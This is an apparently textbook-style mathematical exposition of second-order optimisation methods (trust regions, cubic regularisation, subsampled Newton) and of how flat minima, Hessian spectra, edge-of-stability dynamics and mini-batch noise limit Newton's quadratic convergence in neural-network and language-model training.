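A **line search** fixes a direction and then chooses how far to go. If the Hessian is not positive definite, the method first adds a matrix to make it so, which ensures that the direction points downhill. It then tries the full step and shortens it, for instance by half, if the loss has not fallen enough. On $\log(e^{2x} + e^{-2x})$ from $x = 0.7$, where plain Newton diverged in the previous section, the full step to $-1.35$ raises the function from 1.46 to 2.70. Half that step, to $-0.32$, lowers it to 0.89. Two more full steps bring the iterate within 0.003 of the minimum.

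A **trust region** fixes the length first. The method minimises the quadratic model over all steps no longer than a radius $\Delta$. If the loss falls about as much as the model predicted, the radius can grow, and if not, the method rejects the step and shrinks the radius. The best step $s$ satisfies

$$(H + \rho I)\,s = -\nabla L,$$

where $\rho$ is zero if the step ends inside the region, and is otherwise large enough that $H + \rho I$ has no negative eigenvalue. The trust region thus sets the damping automatically, and sets it high enough, which Rowan's fixed value did not. It can even leave an exact saddle. At the origin of $x^2 - y^2$ the gradient is zero, but the model falls along $y$, so the best step runs a distance $\Delta$ in that direction.

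**Cubic regularisation** replaces the hard limit by a penalty on long steps. It minimises

$$\nabla L^\top s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,s^\top H s + \tfrac{\sigma}{3}\|s\|^3,$$

where the method adjusts $\sigma$ as it goes. The minimiser satisfies the same equation as before with $\rho = \sigma\|s\|$, so the damping is proportional to the length of the step. Near a minimum the steps become short and the damping fades with them, at the pace that the quadratic rate requires. From the origin of $x^2 - y^2$ the method moves $2/\sigma$ along $y$.

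All three allow fast local convergence. Near a minimum with a positive definite Hessian, a well-designed line search accepts the full Newton step and a trust region stops restricting it. The next section covers minima that form a continuous surface. Methods that use the Gauss–Newton matrix avoid the pull towards saddles more simply, because that matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but for the same reason they cannot use negative curvature to escape a saddle.

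### How many steps in the worst case?

These safeguards ensure that the gradient eventually becomes small from any starting point, provided the loss is smooth and bounded below. Theorists count the steps needed, in the worst case, to bring the gradient norm below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The table follows *Worst-case evaluation complexity and optimality of second-order methods for nonconvex smooth optimization* (Cartis, Gould and Toint, 2017) and omits constant factors.

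| Method | Worst-case steps | For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest descent | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 1,000,000 |
| Plain Newton | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ or more | 1,000,000 or more |
| Newton with a standard trust region | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 1,000,000 |
| Cubic regularisation | $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ | about 32,000 |

While the gradient norm exceeds $\varepsilon$, each well-chosen step of steepest descent lowers the loss by at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The total decrease in the loss is bounded, so there are at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{-2}$ such steps, which gives the first entry. Under cubic regularisation, a step that leaves the gradient norm above $\varepsilon$ has length at least of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. It lowers the loss by at least a constant times the cube of its length, and therefore by at least a constant times $\varepsilon^{3/2}$.

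In the worst case, Newton's method does no better than steepest descent, even though it uses curvature. Cartis and colleagues prove this by constructing a bad function for each $\varepsilon$. Along one coordinate, at the $k$-th iterate, the function has height $f_k = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}k\varepsilon^2$, slope $-2\varepsilon f_k$ and curvature $4f_k^2$. The length of the Newton step is the size of the slope divided by the curvature, or $\varepsilon/(2f_k)$, and the step lowers the function by only $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2$. The quadratic model has zero slope at the end of the step, but the function's curvature changes along the way, so the next iterate has almost the same slope as the last. The function takes $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps to fall from 1 to about one half.

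The curvature is positive at all these iterates, so saddles do not cause the slowness. The slowness also occurs when the curvature changes gradually along the path. Cartis and colleagues show this by adding a second coordinate in which each step has length of order one, which spreads the change over a longer distance and keeps the Hessian Lipschitz continuous along the whole path. They also show that no method in a broad class of Newton variants can improve on the order $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ when the Hessian is Lipschitz continuous, so cubic regularisation achieves the best possible order in this class.

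A point with a small gradient may still be a saddle, so a stricter criterion also requires that no Hessian eigenvalue lie below $-\varepsilon_H$. According to *Adaptive norms for deep learning with regularized Newton methods* (Kohler, Adolphs and Lucchi, 2019), trust regions and cubic regularisation both achieve this within about $\varepsilon_H^{-3}$ steps. The cube comes from the loss decrease guaranteed at each step. When the Hessian is Lipschitz, a direction of curvature $-\varepsilon_H$ may curve upward after a distance of order $\varepsilon_H$, so moving along it is guaranteed to reduce the loss only by an amount of order $\varepsilon_H^3$.

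These global bounds are not convergence rates in the sense of the local theorem, and they grow much faster as the tolerance tightens. Making the gradient tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the bound on the number of steps by 100 for a trust region and by about 32 for cubic regularisation, whereas even linear convergence would add only a fixed number of steps. The bounds also allow for the least favourable smooth function, so a typical run may reach a critical point in far fewer steps. A method can have the best possible global bound and still never enter a region where the quadratic rate applies.

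Kohler and colleagues tried trust-region Newton methods on real networks. Their best version used an elongated region, shaped by the averages of past gradients that Adam-type optimisers keep, and it consistently beat the usual spherical region. It performed about as well as good first-order methods when measured in backpropagations (the passes through the network that compute derivatives), but it was not competitive in computing time.

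## Does training reach a minimum of the kind the theorem needs?

The safeguards of the previous section bring the gradient close to zero from any start. Whether Newton's method then speeds up depends on the point it is approaching. The local theorem requires a minimum at a finite point with a positive definite Hessian. Such a minimum is isolated, meaning no other minimum lies right next to it. A network's loss can fail this requirement in three ways: it can be too flat at the minimum, its minimum can lie infinitely far away, or its minima can form a continuous curve or surface. Plain Newton loses its quadratic rate in each case. Training may also stop long before it reaches any minimum, as it usually does for language models.

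### A minimum that is too flat

The simplest example is $x^4$ from the first section, whose curvature vanishes at its minimum. The slope is $4x^3$ and the curvature $12x^2$, so the Newton update is

$$x - \frac{4x^3}{12x^2} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,x.$$

At this fixed factor of 2/3, each additional correct decimal digit takes about 5.7 steps, and reducing the error from 1 to $10^{-16}$ takes 91. Convergence is slower on flatter functions. For $x^p$ with even $p$, the factor is $(p-2)/(p-1)$, which is 4/5 for $x^6$.

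Even without the quadratic rate, Newton's method uses curvature to converge in far fewer steps than gradient descent here. From $x = 1$, it needs 18 steps to bring the error below 0.001. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 needs about 1.25 million, because the slope shrinks much faster than the error.

In one dimension, tripling the step is an easy fix because it lands exactly on the minimum. But a network has many directions, and tripling the step along one with ordinary curvature multiplies the error by $-2$.

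Points like this arise when a network has more units than its task needs. For example, if the two-weight network of the previous section has a target of 0 instead of 1, its loss is $\tfrac12(ab)^2$, and the minima are the lines $a = 0$ and $b = 0$. These lines cross at the origin, where every second derivative is zero. Along the diagonal $a = b = x$ the loss is $\tfrac12x^4$, and each Newton step again multiplies both weights by 2/3.

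### A minimum at infinity

A classifier turns its last layer's outputs into a probability for each class, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If the network already ranks the correct class first on every training example, scaling up those outputs raises the probability of the correct class and lowers the loss. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite parameters bring it to zero.

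For one example with two classes, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the margin by which the correct score exceeds the other. When $x$ is large this is almost exactly $e^{-x}$. The slope of $e^{-x}$ is $-e^{-x}$ and its curvature is $e^{-x}$, so the Newton update is

$$x + \frac{e^{-x}}{e^{-x}} = x + 1.$$

Each Newton step adds 1 to the margin and divides the loss by $e \approx 2.718$, so the loss converges linearly and takes 37 steps to fall from 1 to $10^{-16}$. The distance to the minimum stays infinite, so the theorem, which bounds that distance, does not apply. Gradient descent is slower, because its loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps, and each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps as the last.

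Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, moves the minimum to a finite point. With a penalty of $0.00005\,x^2$ added to $e^{-x}$, the minimum is at about $x = 7.23$ and the curvature there is positive. Starting from 0, Newton's method first takes five steps of length close to 1. Once it is near the minimum, it converges quadratically again, with errors of 0.59, 0.13, 0.008 and 0.00003 after steps seven to ten.

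### A curve of minima

The third failure needs two variables. Rebjock and Boumal use the function

$$f(x, y) = \tfrac12(x^2 + 1)\,y^2,$$

which has a minimum at every point of the line $y = 0$. On the line, the curvature is $x^2 + 1$ across it and zero along it. The line is a valley floor whose walls get steeper as $x$ moves away from zero. Working out the Newton step gives

$$x \;\to\; \frac{2x(x^2-1)}{3x^2-1}, \qquad y \;\to\; \frac{2x^2}{3x^2-1}\,y.$$

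The update for $x$ does not depend on $y$, because the slope and the curvature in the $x$ direction both shrink like $y^2$, and Newton's method in effect divides the slope by the curvature. The iterate therefore moves the same distance along the valley however close it is to the floor.

| Step | $x$ | Distance to the minima, $\lvert y\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.002 |
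| 2 | 1.85 | 0.0014 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | −0.08 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | −0.15 | 0.000013 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 0.00000065 |
| 7 | −0.85 | 0.00000020 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.00000025 |

The factor on $y$ depends on $x$. It is tiny near $x = 0$ and unbounded near $x = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$. From almost every start, $|y|$ halves per step on average, because in the long run the values of $x$ follow a Cauchy distribution, over which the logarithm of the factor averages to $\log\tfrac12$. So the method approaches the line at an erratic linear rate, but $x$ does not converge.

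A single step can also land far from every minimum. Rebjock and Boumal choose starting points close to both the line and the bad value of $x$. From $y = 0.01$ and $x \approx 0.5773$, one step lands at a distance of about 67 from the nearest minimum, and starting closer to the line along their path makes the jump longer. The Hessian is invertible at that starting point, so replacing the inverse with a pseudo-inverse (which ignores zero eigenvalues) changes nothing.

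The Gauss–Newton matrix works much better than the Hessian here. The function is half the sum of the squares of the residuals $xy$ and $y$, and the Gauss–Newton step goes from $(x, y)$ directly to $(x, 0)$. The Hessian does worse on this example because of the part that Gauss–Newton drops.

### Why networks have flat directions

Such valleys can arise when a network has more parameters than residuals. A network with a million parameters, trained with squared error on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with ten outputs each, has 500,000 residuals. If all the residuals are zero, the Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, whose rank is at most 500,000, so at least half of the eigenvalues are zero. Rebjock and Boumal show that if the matrix of output derivatives has the same rank $r$ everywhere near the perfect fits, those fits form a smooth surface of dimension $n - r$, where $n$ is the number of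 parameters.

Symmetries also prevent minima from being isolated, even in networks with no surplus parameters. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into the unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so each unit gives a curve of parameters with equal loss. *On the Quadratic Convergence of the Cubic Regularization Method* (Yue, Zhou and So, 2018) gives an example with rotations. If a loss depends on a matrix $U$ only through $UU^\top$, replacing $U$ with $UR$ for any rotation $R$ does not change it. When $U$ has at least two columns, such a loss therefore has no isolated minimum, except possibly at $U = 0$.

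Language models contain the same structure. In an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, the value and output matrices affect the result only through their product. Multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse therefore leaves the result unchanged. For a head of dimension 64, this gives $64^2 = 4{,}096$ flat directions at any minimum, so a model with 192 such heads has about 786,000 from this symmetry alone.

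Weight decay removes some of these flat directions and leaves others. For the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, the minima form the curve $ab = 1$. Adding the penalty $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(a^2+b^2)$ leaves two isolated minima, where the two weights are equal and the smallest eigenvalue is $2\kappa$. The theorem applies again, but its guaranteed range is proportional to that eigenvalue, so it is very small when $\kappa = 0.0001$. Rotations do not change the sum of squared weights, so weight decay leaves their flat directions exactly flat.

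### The measured spectra of trained networks

Measurements on small networks agree with this account. Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, trained a two-layer convolutional network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and found that the Hessian's rank fell during training, leaving many eigenvalues at zero by the end. Earlier studies of image classifiers found many small eigenvalues and a few large ones, roughly one per class.

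The most detailed measurement on a language model comes from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They used Adam to train a transformer with 168 million parameters, including embeddings, on 3 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text, in batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. At checkpoints, they ran the Lanczos process for 1,200 steps, enough to resolve eigenvalues down to roughly 1/1,500,000 of the largest.

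For the two smaller batch sizes, Meterez and colleagues found a group of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the model's vocabulary. A language model's classes are its tokens, so this matches the older pattern. The group makes up 0.005 per cent of the spectrum, and its eigenvectors lie mostly in the last layer, which scores the possible next tokens. At batch size 1,024 the group disappears, which they attribute to Adam's rescaling of the parameters.

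The large eigenvalues are followed by a long tail of smaller ones. In the Gauss–Newton matrix, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue falls roughly as $i^{-0.96}$, so the ten-millionth is about 80 times smaller than the hundred-thousandth. In the full Hessian, the decline is slower, at about $i^{-0.65}$. The tail has the same shape at every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling, though the method's resolution limits how far down it can be measured. The measured spectrum slopes towards zero with no visible gap, whereas in an idealised valley some eigenvalues are clearly positive and the rest are exactly zero. There is therefore no natural place to separate the directions that matter from those one can ignore.

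A surplus of parameters cannot explain this tail. The model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than the number of training outputs (3 billion tokens with 8,192 outputs each), so the counting argument does not require any zero eigenvalues. Symmetries account for some flat directions, but fewer than one per cent by the count above.

The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, which it cannot have at a minimum. After Adam's rescaling, the largest negative ones matched the positive ones in size at batch size 64 and far exceeded them at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in one type of layer. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is units in those layers that have almost stopped responding. Adam divides by the typical size of past gradients, so it magnifies directions in which the gradient has nearly vanished. If they are right, rescaling exaggerates the negative curvature. It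 cannot create negative curvature, however, because multiplying the Hessian by a positive definite matrix never changes the number of negative eigenvalues.

Larger models offer only rough evidence. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and found very large negative eigenvalues. They ran only ten Lanczos steps, which approximate the 120 billion eigenvalues with ten values. They also used a public text collection because OpenAI has not released its training data, and a model need not be at a minimum of a loss it wasn't trained on. *HessFormer* (2025), which measured a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, was also limited to ten steps by rounding errors. The smaller Pythia models give a fairer test because their training data is public. On a sample of that data, Granziol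 and Juarev found a few large eigenvalues well separated from the rest.

### Getting the quadratic rate back

A valley of minima does not rule out fast convergence. What matters is how the loss rises from the valley floor. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of minima, $L^*$ the loss there, and $\operatorname{dist}(\theta, \mathcal S)$ the distance from $\theta$ to the nearest minimum. For some $\mu > 0$ and all $\theta$ near the set, three conditions common in the literature are

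$$L(\theta) - L^* \le \frac{1}{2\mu}\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2, \qquad \mu\,\operatorname{dist}(\theta,\mathcal S) \le \|\nabla L(\theta)\|, \qquad L(\theta) - L^* \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\operatorname{dist}(\theta,\mathcal S)^2.$$

Rebjock and Boumal prove that, for twice continuously differentiable functions, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the error bound and quadratic growth are equivalent near a minimum, up to a slight change in the constant $\mu$. They hold exactly when the minima form a smooth surface and the Hessian is positive definite in the directions perpendicular to that surface.

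The valley $\tfrac12(x^2+1)y^2$ passes the test, since its gradient is at least as long as $|y|$, the distance to the line. The other two examples fail because the loss divided by the squared gradient grows without limit. For $x^4$ this ratio is $1/(16x^2)$, which grows as $x$ approaches the minimum, and for $e^{-x}$ it is $e^x$, which grows as $x$ increases.

Yue and colleagues proved that cubic regularisation converges quadratically under the error bound. An earlier result for this kind of function had given only order 4/3 for the loss values. The method, described in the previous section, adds damping proportional to the length of the step, which near the valley is comparable to the distance from the floor. Along the floor, the damping prevents division by tiny curvatures from producing very long steps, so the iterate moves at most a multiple of that distance. Across the valley, the damping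 is small compared with the true curvature and leaves an error of the order of the distance squared.

On the valley function with $\sigma = 1$, starting again from $(0.5, 0.001)$, the first step moves $x$ by only 0.0005 and reduces $y$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The second step reduces $y$ to about $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. Plain Newton was still at $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ after eight steps.

Where the condition fails, the same damping slows progress further. On $x^4$, a plain Newton step always removes a third of the error. With $\sigma = 1$, a cubic-regularised step removes 15 per cent from 0.01 and only 2 per cent from 0.0001. On $e^{-x}$ at $x = 10$, the damping shrinks the Newton step from 1 to less than 0.01.

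Other methods recover all or nearly all of the speed. The table lists the theoretical guarantees near non-isolated minima that meet the condition. The order is the power of the old error that bounds the new error, so quadratic convergence is order 2.

| Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Plain Newton | none: one step can leave the neighbourhood |
| Cubic regularisation | order 2 |
| Damped Gauss–Newton, zero residuals, suitable damping | order 2 |
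| Trust region, each step solved exactly | none: iterates can leave the neighbourhood |
| Trust region, truncated conjugate gradient | any order below 2 |
| Line search with the MINRES solver | any order below 2 |

The trust-region result is odd because solving each step less accurately helps. Near a curved valley, the Hessian usually has slightly negative eigenvalues. On $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ at $a = b = 1.01$, the curvature along $(1,-1)$ is $-0.02$. If there is any negative curvature, however slight, an exact solver's step goes to the edge of the trust region. Rebjock and Boumal (2024), in *Fast convergence of trust-regions for non-isolated minima via analysis of CG*, show why the conjugate gradient method avoids this. It builds its step from the gradient and repeated Hessian-vector products. Near the valley, the gradient is almost perpendicular to the valley floor, so the flat directions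 hardly enter the step before the solver meets its stopping rule. They also show by example that this argument does not extend to quadratic convergence.

Zeng, Milzarek and colleagues (2026), in *A MINRES-based Linesearch Algorithm for Nonconvex Optimization with Non-positive Curvature Detection*, prove a similar result for MINRES, a related solver that works even with negative eigenvalues. They can also guarantee that their method avoids strict saddles, but only when they tune it for a convergence order of at most 4/3.

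Flat directions can make even a single second-order step from a trained network fail. Bui and colleagues used Newton's method for unlearning, or removing the influence of chosen training examples without retraining. With a pseudo-inverse or a small fixed damping, the method often produced enormous updates that ruined the network unless it was tuned carefully. Cubic regularisation, which sets the damping automatically, performed about as well as the best existing unlearning method.

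### Do networks meet the condition?

If a network fits its data exactly with squared error, and its matrix of output derivatives has the same rank throughout a neighbourhood of the perfect fits, the condition holds in that neighbourhood. Duan and Lyu (2025), in *Regularized Overestimated Newton*, list linear residual networks, which have no nonlinear units, among the problems known to satisfy it. A later section covers the main general results for nonlinear networks, which concern very wide ones.

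The condition can also fail in ordinary cases. The constant-rank assumption fails where a network has unnecessary units, as at the origin of $\tfrac12(ab)^2$, where the lines of minima $a=0$ and $b=0$ cross. Cross-entropy without weight decay has no finite minimum when the network classifies every example correctly. No one has proved that the condition holds for transformers of the size people train today.

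The region of fast convergence shrinks with $\mu$, which cannot exceed the smallest positive eigenvalue at the minima. If the eigenvalue tail that Meterez and colleagues measured persists at a minimum, then $\mu$ is at most about a millionth of the largest eigenvalue. The theorem could then hold but guarantee fast convergence only in a region too small for training to enter.

Corners in the loss are a smaller obstacle. The ReLU function has a corner at zero, so the loss of a ReLU network is not twice differentiable everywhere and its Hessian can jump. If the minimum lies away from the corners, the theorem applies in the smooth region around it. If it lies on a corner, Newton's method may never converge. On $\tfrac12x^2 + |x|$, where $|x|$ is the sum of two ReLU units, the method goes from any small positive $x$ to $-1$, then alternates between 1 and $-1$ forever. Many current language models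 use smooth activations, which avoid this problem.

### Language-model training stops early

The theorem concerns behaviour near a minimum, and language-model training generally does not get near one. Developers choose the amount of data and computation in advance and stop when it runs out. Meterez and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla rule, which aims for the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation. In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) stopped training BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, before completing one pass through the data.

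The loss is still falling at that point. Meterez and colleagues fitted the loss in their runs as a constant, about 2.50, plus a term that shrinks as a power of the training length. In nearly all runs the power was close to 1, so doubling the training length roughly halves the gap between the loss and the constant, and each further correct digit takes about ten times as much data. That is slower than linear convergence, let alone quadratic. They attribute this decay to sampling noise, which the next section covers.

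Their measurements also show where the remaining loss sits. In a quadratic model, the direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ and unit eigenvector $u_i$ contributes

$$\frac{(u_i^\top \nabla L)^2}{2\lambda_i}$$

to the gap between the current loss and the model's minimum. At the final checkpoint, with the Gauss–Newton matrix, this contribution fell only as about $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$. If that law held along the whole spectrum, the tenth of the directions with the largest curvature would hold only about 14 per cent of the removable loss. A Newton step would have to be accurate in many millions of weakly curved directions to collect the rest.

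Late in training, however, the loss looks locally quadratic along the path Adam takes. Meterez and colleagues replaced the true loss with a quadratic model built on the Gauss–Newton matrix and continued training on that. Early in training, the quadratic model failed almost at once. From the checkpoint at 90 per cent of the run, it predicted the fall in the true loss to within a tenth for a further 8 to 10 per cent of the budget. But a full Newton step would leave Adam's path, because it goes to the minimum of the quadratic model, which is furthest away in the flattest directions.

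Over the wider landscape, the loss behaves less like a convex function. Tran and colleagues tested whether moving against the gradient brings the parameters closer to the end point of a previous run, as it must for a convex loss. It did on average for CIFAR-10 and BERT, but not for GPT-2 or ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The test is imperfect because the previous run may have ended in a different valley from the one the new run was heading for.

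### The edge of stability

Curvature also changes during training, partly in response to the step size. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ diverges on a fixed quadratic if any eigenvalue $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\alpha$, because the factor $1 - \alpha\lambda$ from the previous section then has magnitude greater than 1. In full-batch training of neural networks, the largest eigenvalue typically rises to this threshold and then hovers around it. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability in 2021. The loss keeps falling over the long run there, although the quadratic model predicts divergence.

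The loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ shows how this is possible. Its minima form the curve $ab = 1$, and the curvature across that curve is $a^2 + b^2$. With step size $\alpha = 0.5$ the threshold is 4, and the minimum at $(2, 0.5)$ has curvature 4.25. Each step multiplies a small error there by about $-1.125$, so the iterates swing from side to side by growing amounts. But each step also multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1 - \alpha^2(ab-1)^2$, so the swings bring the two weights closer together and move the iterates along the curve towards flatter minima. Once the curvature has fallen below 4, the swings die out.

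This stabilising effect comes from the change in curvature as the parameters move, which the quadratic model leaves out. The same change appears in the local theorem as the constant $M$, and a large $M$ shrinks the region of fast convergence. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives a differential equation for the smooth path around which the iterates oscillate. According to Meterez and colleagues, the equation matches real training runs with gradient descent and with adaptive methods such as Adam.

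The end point of training depends on the step size $\alpha$ as well as on the loss. Along a valley, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below $2/\alpha$, so lowering $\alpha$ at the end of a run lets it settle at sharper points. Damped Newton-type methods have no such threshold near a valley that meets the error bound, so they could converge to minima that gradient descent would leave.

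Tracking curvature during training takes a lot of compute in large models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), from researchers at Meta, proposes a substitute for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian that can be computed in fewer than ten forward passes once the update direction is known.

Meterez and colleagues tested whether their own model trained at the edge of stability. At each checkpoint, they built the quadratic model, froze Adam's rescaling, and varied the learning rate and batch size to see which combinations diverged. At large batch sizes, training ran at the edge Cohen and colleagues had described. At small and medium batch sizes, it ran at a different edge, set by noise in the mini-batch gradients, where reducing the batch size was enough to make the quadratic model diverge.

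## What does mini-batch noise do to the rate?

Newton's method converges quadratically only if the gradient is exact or its error shrinks as fast as the distance to the minimum. A mini-batch gradient meets neither condition, because at a fixed batch size its error generally does not shrink toward zero as the parameters approach the minimum.

### The noise floor

Take a loss with one parameter, $L(\theta) = \tfrac12 h\theta^2$, whose minimum is at 0 and whose curvature is $h$. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the gradient from a single random example. (In the earlier sections $\sigma$ was the cubic penalty.) Averaging over a batch of $B$ independent examples reduces the noise by $\sqrt B$, so the mini-batch gradient is

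$$g = h\theta + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt B}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is random with mean zero and variance one. Suppose the optimiser knows $h$ exactly. A full Newton step then leads to

$$\theta - \frac{g}{h} = -\frac{\sigma}{h\sqrt B}\,\xi.$$

On a quadratic, the step cancels the old error and leaves only noise. The new error is about $\sigma/(h\sqrt B)$, no matter how far from the minimum the step started. With $\sigma/h = 1$ and $B = 100$, the first step brings the error to about 0.1, and later steps keep it there.

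Shorter steps can average the noise away. If the optimiser multiplies the $k$-th Newton step by $1/k$, the error after $k$ steps is $\sigma/(h\sqrt B)$ times the average of $k$ independent noise terms. Its typical size is $\sigma/(h\sqrt{Bk})$, and the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2hBk}.$$

The loss falls only as $1/k$, even though the optimiser uses the exact curvature. Meterez and colleagues measured roughly this slower-than-linear decay in their language-model runs. The formula depends on $B$ and $k$ only through their product, the total number of examples. Ten thousand steps on batches of 100 therefore leave the same expected loss as one step on a million examples.

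The other remedy is to enlarge the batch. With $\sigma/h = 1$, errors that square at each step need batches that square as well:

| Step | Error to reach | Batch size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ | $10^4$ |
| 2 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^8$ |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{16}$ |

The last batch is over three million times the 3 billion tokens that Meterez and colleagues used for a whole run. Even for linear convergence, cutting the error tenfold per step requires each batch to be 100 times larger than the one before.

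The noise floor disappears in two cases. If each batch contains the whole of a finite training set, there is no sampling noise, and Newton's method can converge quadratically on the training loss. The successes in the next section rely on full batches. If the network can fit every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so the noise shrinks to zero as the optimiser approaches it. Language models trained on fresh text cannot fit every example perfectly, because the same opening can continue in many ways and no model can predict every next token with certainty.

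### Noise in the gradient and noise in the Hessian

A second-order method may also estimate the Hessian from a sample, and noise in that estimate does less harm than noise in the gradient. If the gradient in the example above is exact but the estimated curvature is $h(1+\delta)$, the Newton step multiplies the error by $\delta/(1+\delta)$. With a small constant $\delta$, convergence is only linear, as with constant damping, but the error still shrinks to zero.

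Bollapragada, Byrd and Nocedal (2016), in *Exact and Inexact Subsampled Newton Methods for Optimization*, put both effects into one bound. Let the method draw $B_g$ examples for the gradient and $B_H$ for the Hessian, with single-example noise levels $\sigma$ and $\sigma_H$. If every sampled Hessian has eigenvalues of at least $\mu$, and $M$ limits how fast the Hessian changes, the expected error after a full step is at most

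$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left[\frac{M}{2}\,e_k^2 \;+\; \frac{\sigma_H}{\sqrt{B_H}}\,e_k \;+\; \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{B_g}}\right].$$

The squared term comes from the local theorem. Hessian noise adds a term proportional to the current error, and gradient noise adds a term independent of that error.

Bollapragada and colleagues derive how fast the sample sizes must grow. Linear convergence requires $B_g$ to grow geometrically, while $B_H$ can stay constant. Superlinear convergence requires $B_g$ to grow faster than geometrically and $B_H$ to grow without bound, at any rate. To keep the quadratic rate, both noise terms must shrink in proportion to $e_k^2$, which requires $B_H$ proportional to $1/e_k^2$ and $B_g$ proportional to $1/e_k^4$. With all constants equal to one, a step from an error of 0.01 needs about 10,000 examples for the Hessian and 100 million for the gradient.

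A superlinear rate can also be only slightly better than a linear one. *Sub-Sampled Newton Methods II* (2016) proves superlinear convergence for a method whose Hessian estimates improve only logarithmically with the number of steps. Step $k$ then multiplies the error by about $1/\ln(3+k)$. This factor drops below one half at the fifth step but is still about 0.22 at the hundredth, so over a hundred steps the method behaves much like a linearly convergent one.

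Na, Dereziński and Mahoney (2022), in *Hessian Averaging in Stochastic Newton Methods Achieves Superlinear Convergence*, avoid growing Hessian samples altogether. Their method keeps a running average of all past Hessian estimates and uses it in the Newton step, with a line search to set the length. Near the minimum the true Hessian hardly changes, so averaging $k$ estimates reduces the noise by about $\sqrt k$ at no extra sampling cost. A single example per step is enough. The error after $k$ steps eventually shrinks as

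$$\left(\Upsilon\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{k}}\right)^{k},$$

where $\Upsilon$ is proportional to the noise in one Hessian estimate, relative to the smallest eigenvalue. This is superlinear, but far from quadratic. With $\Upsilon = 10$, the expression in brackets is about 0.3 at step 10,000 and 0.04 at step one million.

The average also includes Hessians from early in the run, when the parameters were far from the minimum, and their influence fades slowly. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, and suppose $\Upsilon$ is about as large as $\kappa$, which is typical of small samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method gets near the minimum after $\kappa^2$ steps, starts to converge superlinearly after $\kappa^3$, and reaches the full rate after $\kappa^4$. For $\kappa = 100$, these are ten thousand, one million and a hundred million steps. Na and colleagues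 reduce these counts with a weighted average that favours recent Hessians. Superlinear convergence then begins after about $\kappa^2$ steps, and the rate is worse only by a factor of $\sqrt{\log k}$ inside the bracket.

These results do not carry over easily to neural networks. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss, with exact loss values and gradients. Meterez and colleagues found curvatures that differ by a factor of more than a million, so $\kappa^2$ exceeds a trillion. Most importantly, averaging Hessians does not reduce gradient noise, which limits how far the error can fall.

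### What noisy curvature can gain in the worst case

Old gradients are harder to reuse than old Hessians because the gradient changes with every step. However, the Hessian times the last step approximates that change, so a method can use it to update an old gradient estimate instead of starting again.

*Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2020) builds an algorithm on this idea. The algorithm occasionally computes an accurate gradient from a large batch. Between these computations, it updates the gradient estimate by adding sampled Hessian-vector products along the path just travelled, with more samples for longer steps. It then takes an ordinary gradient-descent step, so it uses curvature to reduce noise and never inverts a Hessian.

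They also prove that no method can do better in general. Their measure is the number of noisy derivative samples needed, in the worst case, to bring the gradient norm below $\varepsilon$ on a smooth non-convex function:

| Derivatives available | Exact | For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | Noisy | For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 1,000,000 | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $10^{12}$ |
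| Gradient and Hessian | $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ | about 32,000 | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $10^9$ |
| Up to the third | $\varepsilon^{-4/3}$ | 10,000 | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $10^9$ |

Noisy derivatives beyond the Hessian don't improve the bound, although each further order does when the derivatives are exact. Part of the gain in the second row comes from assuming a smoother function, one whose Hessian is Lipschitz continuous. Under that assumption, methods that use only noisy gradients already achieve $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$, so adding Hessian samples improves the bound by a factor of about 32 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

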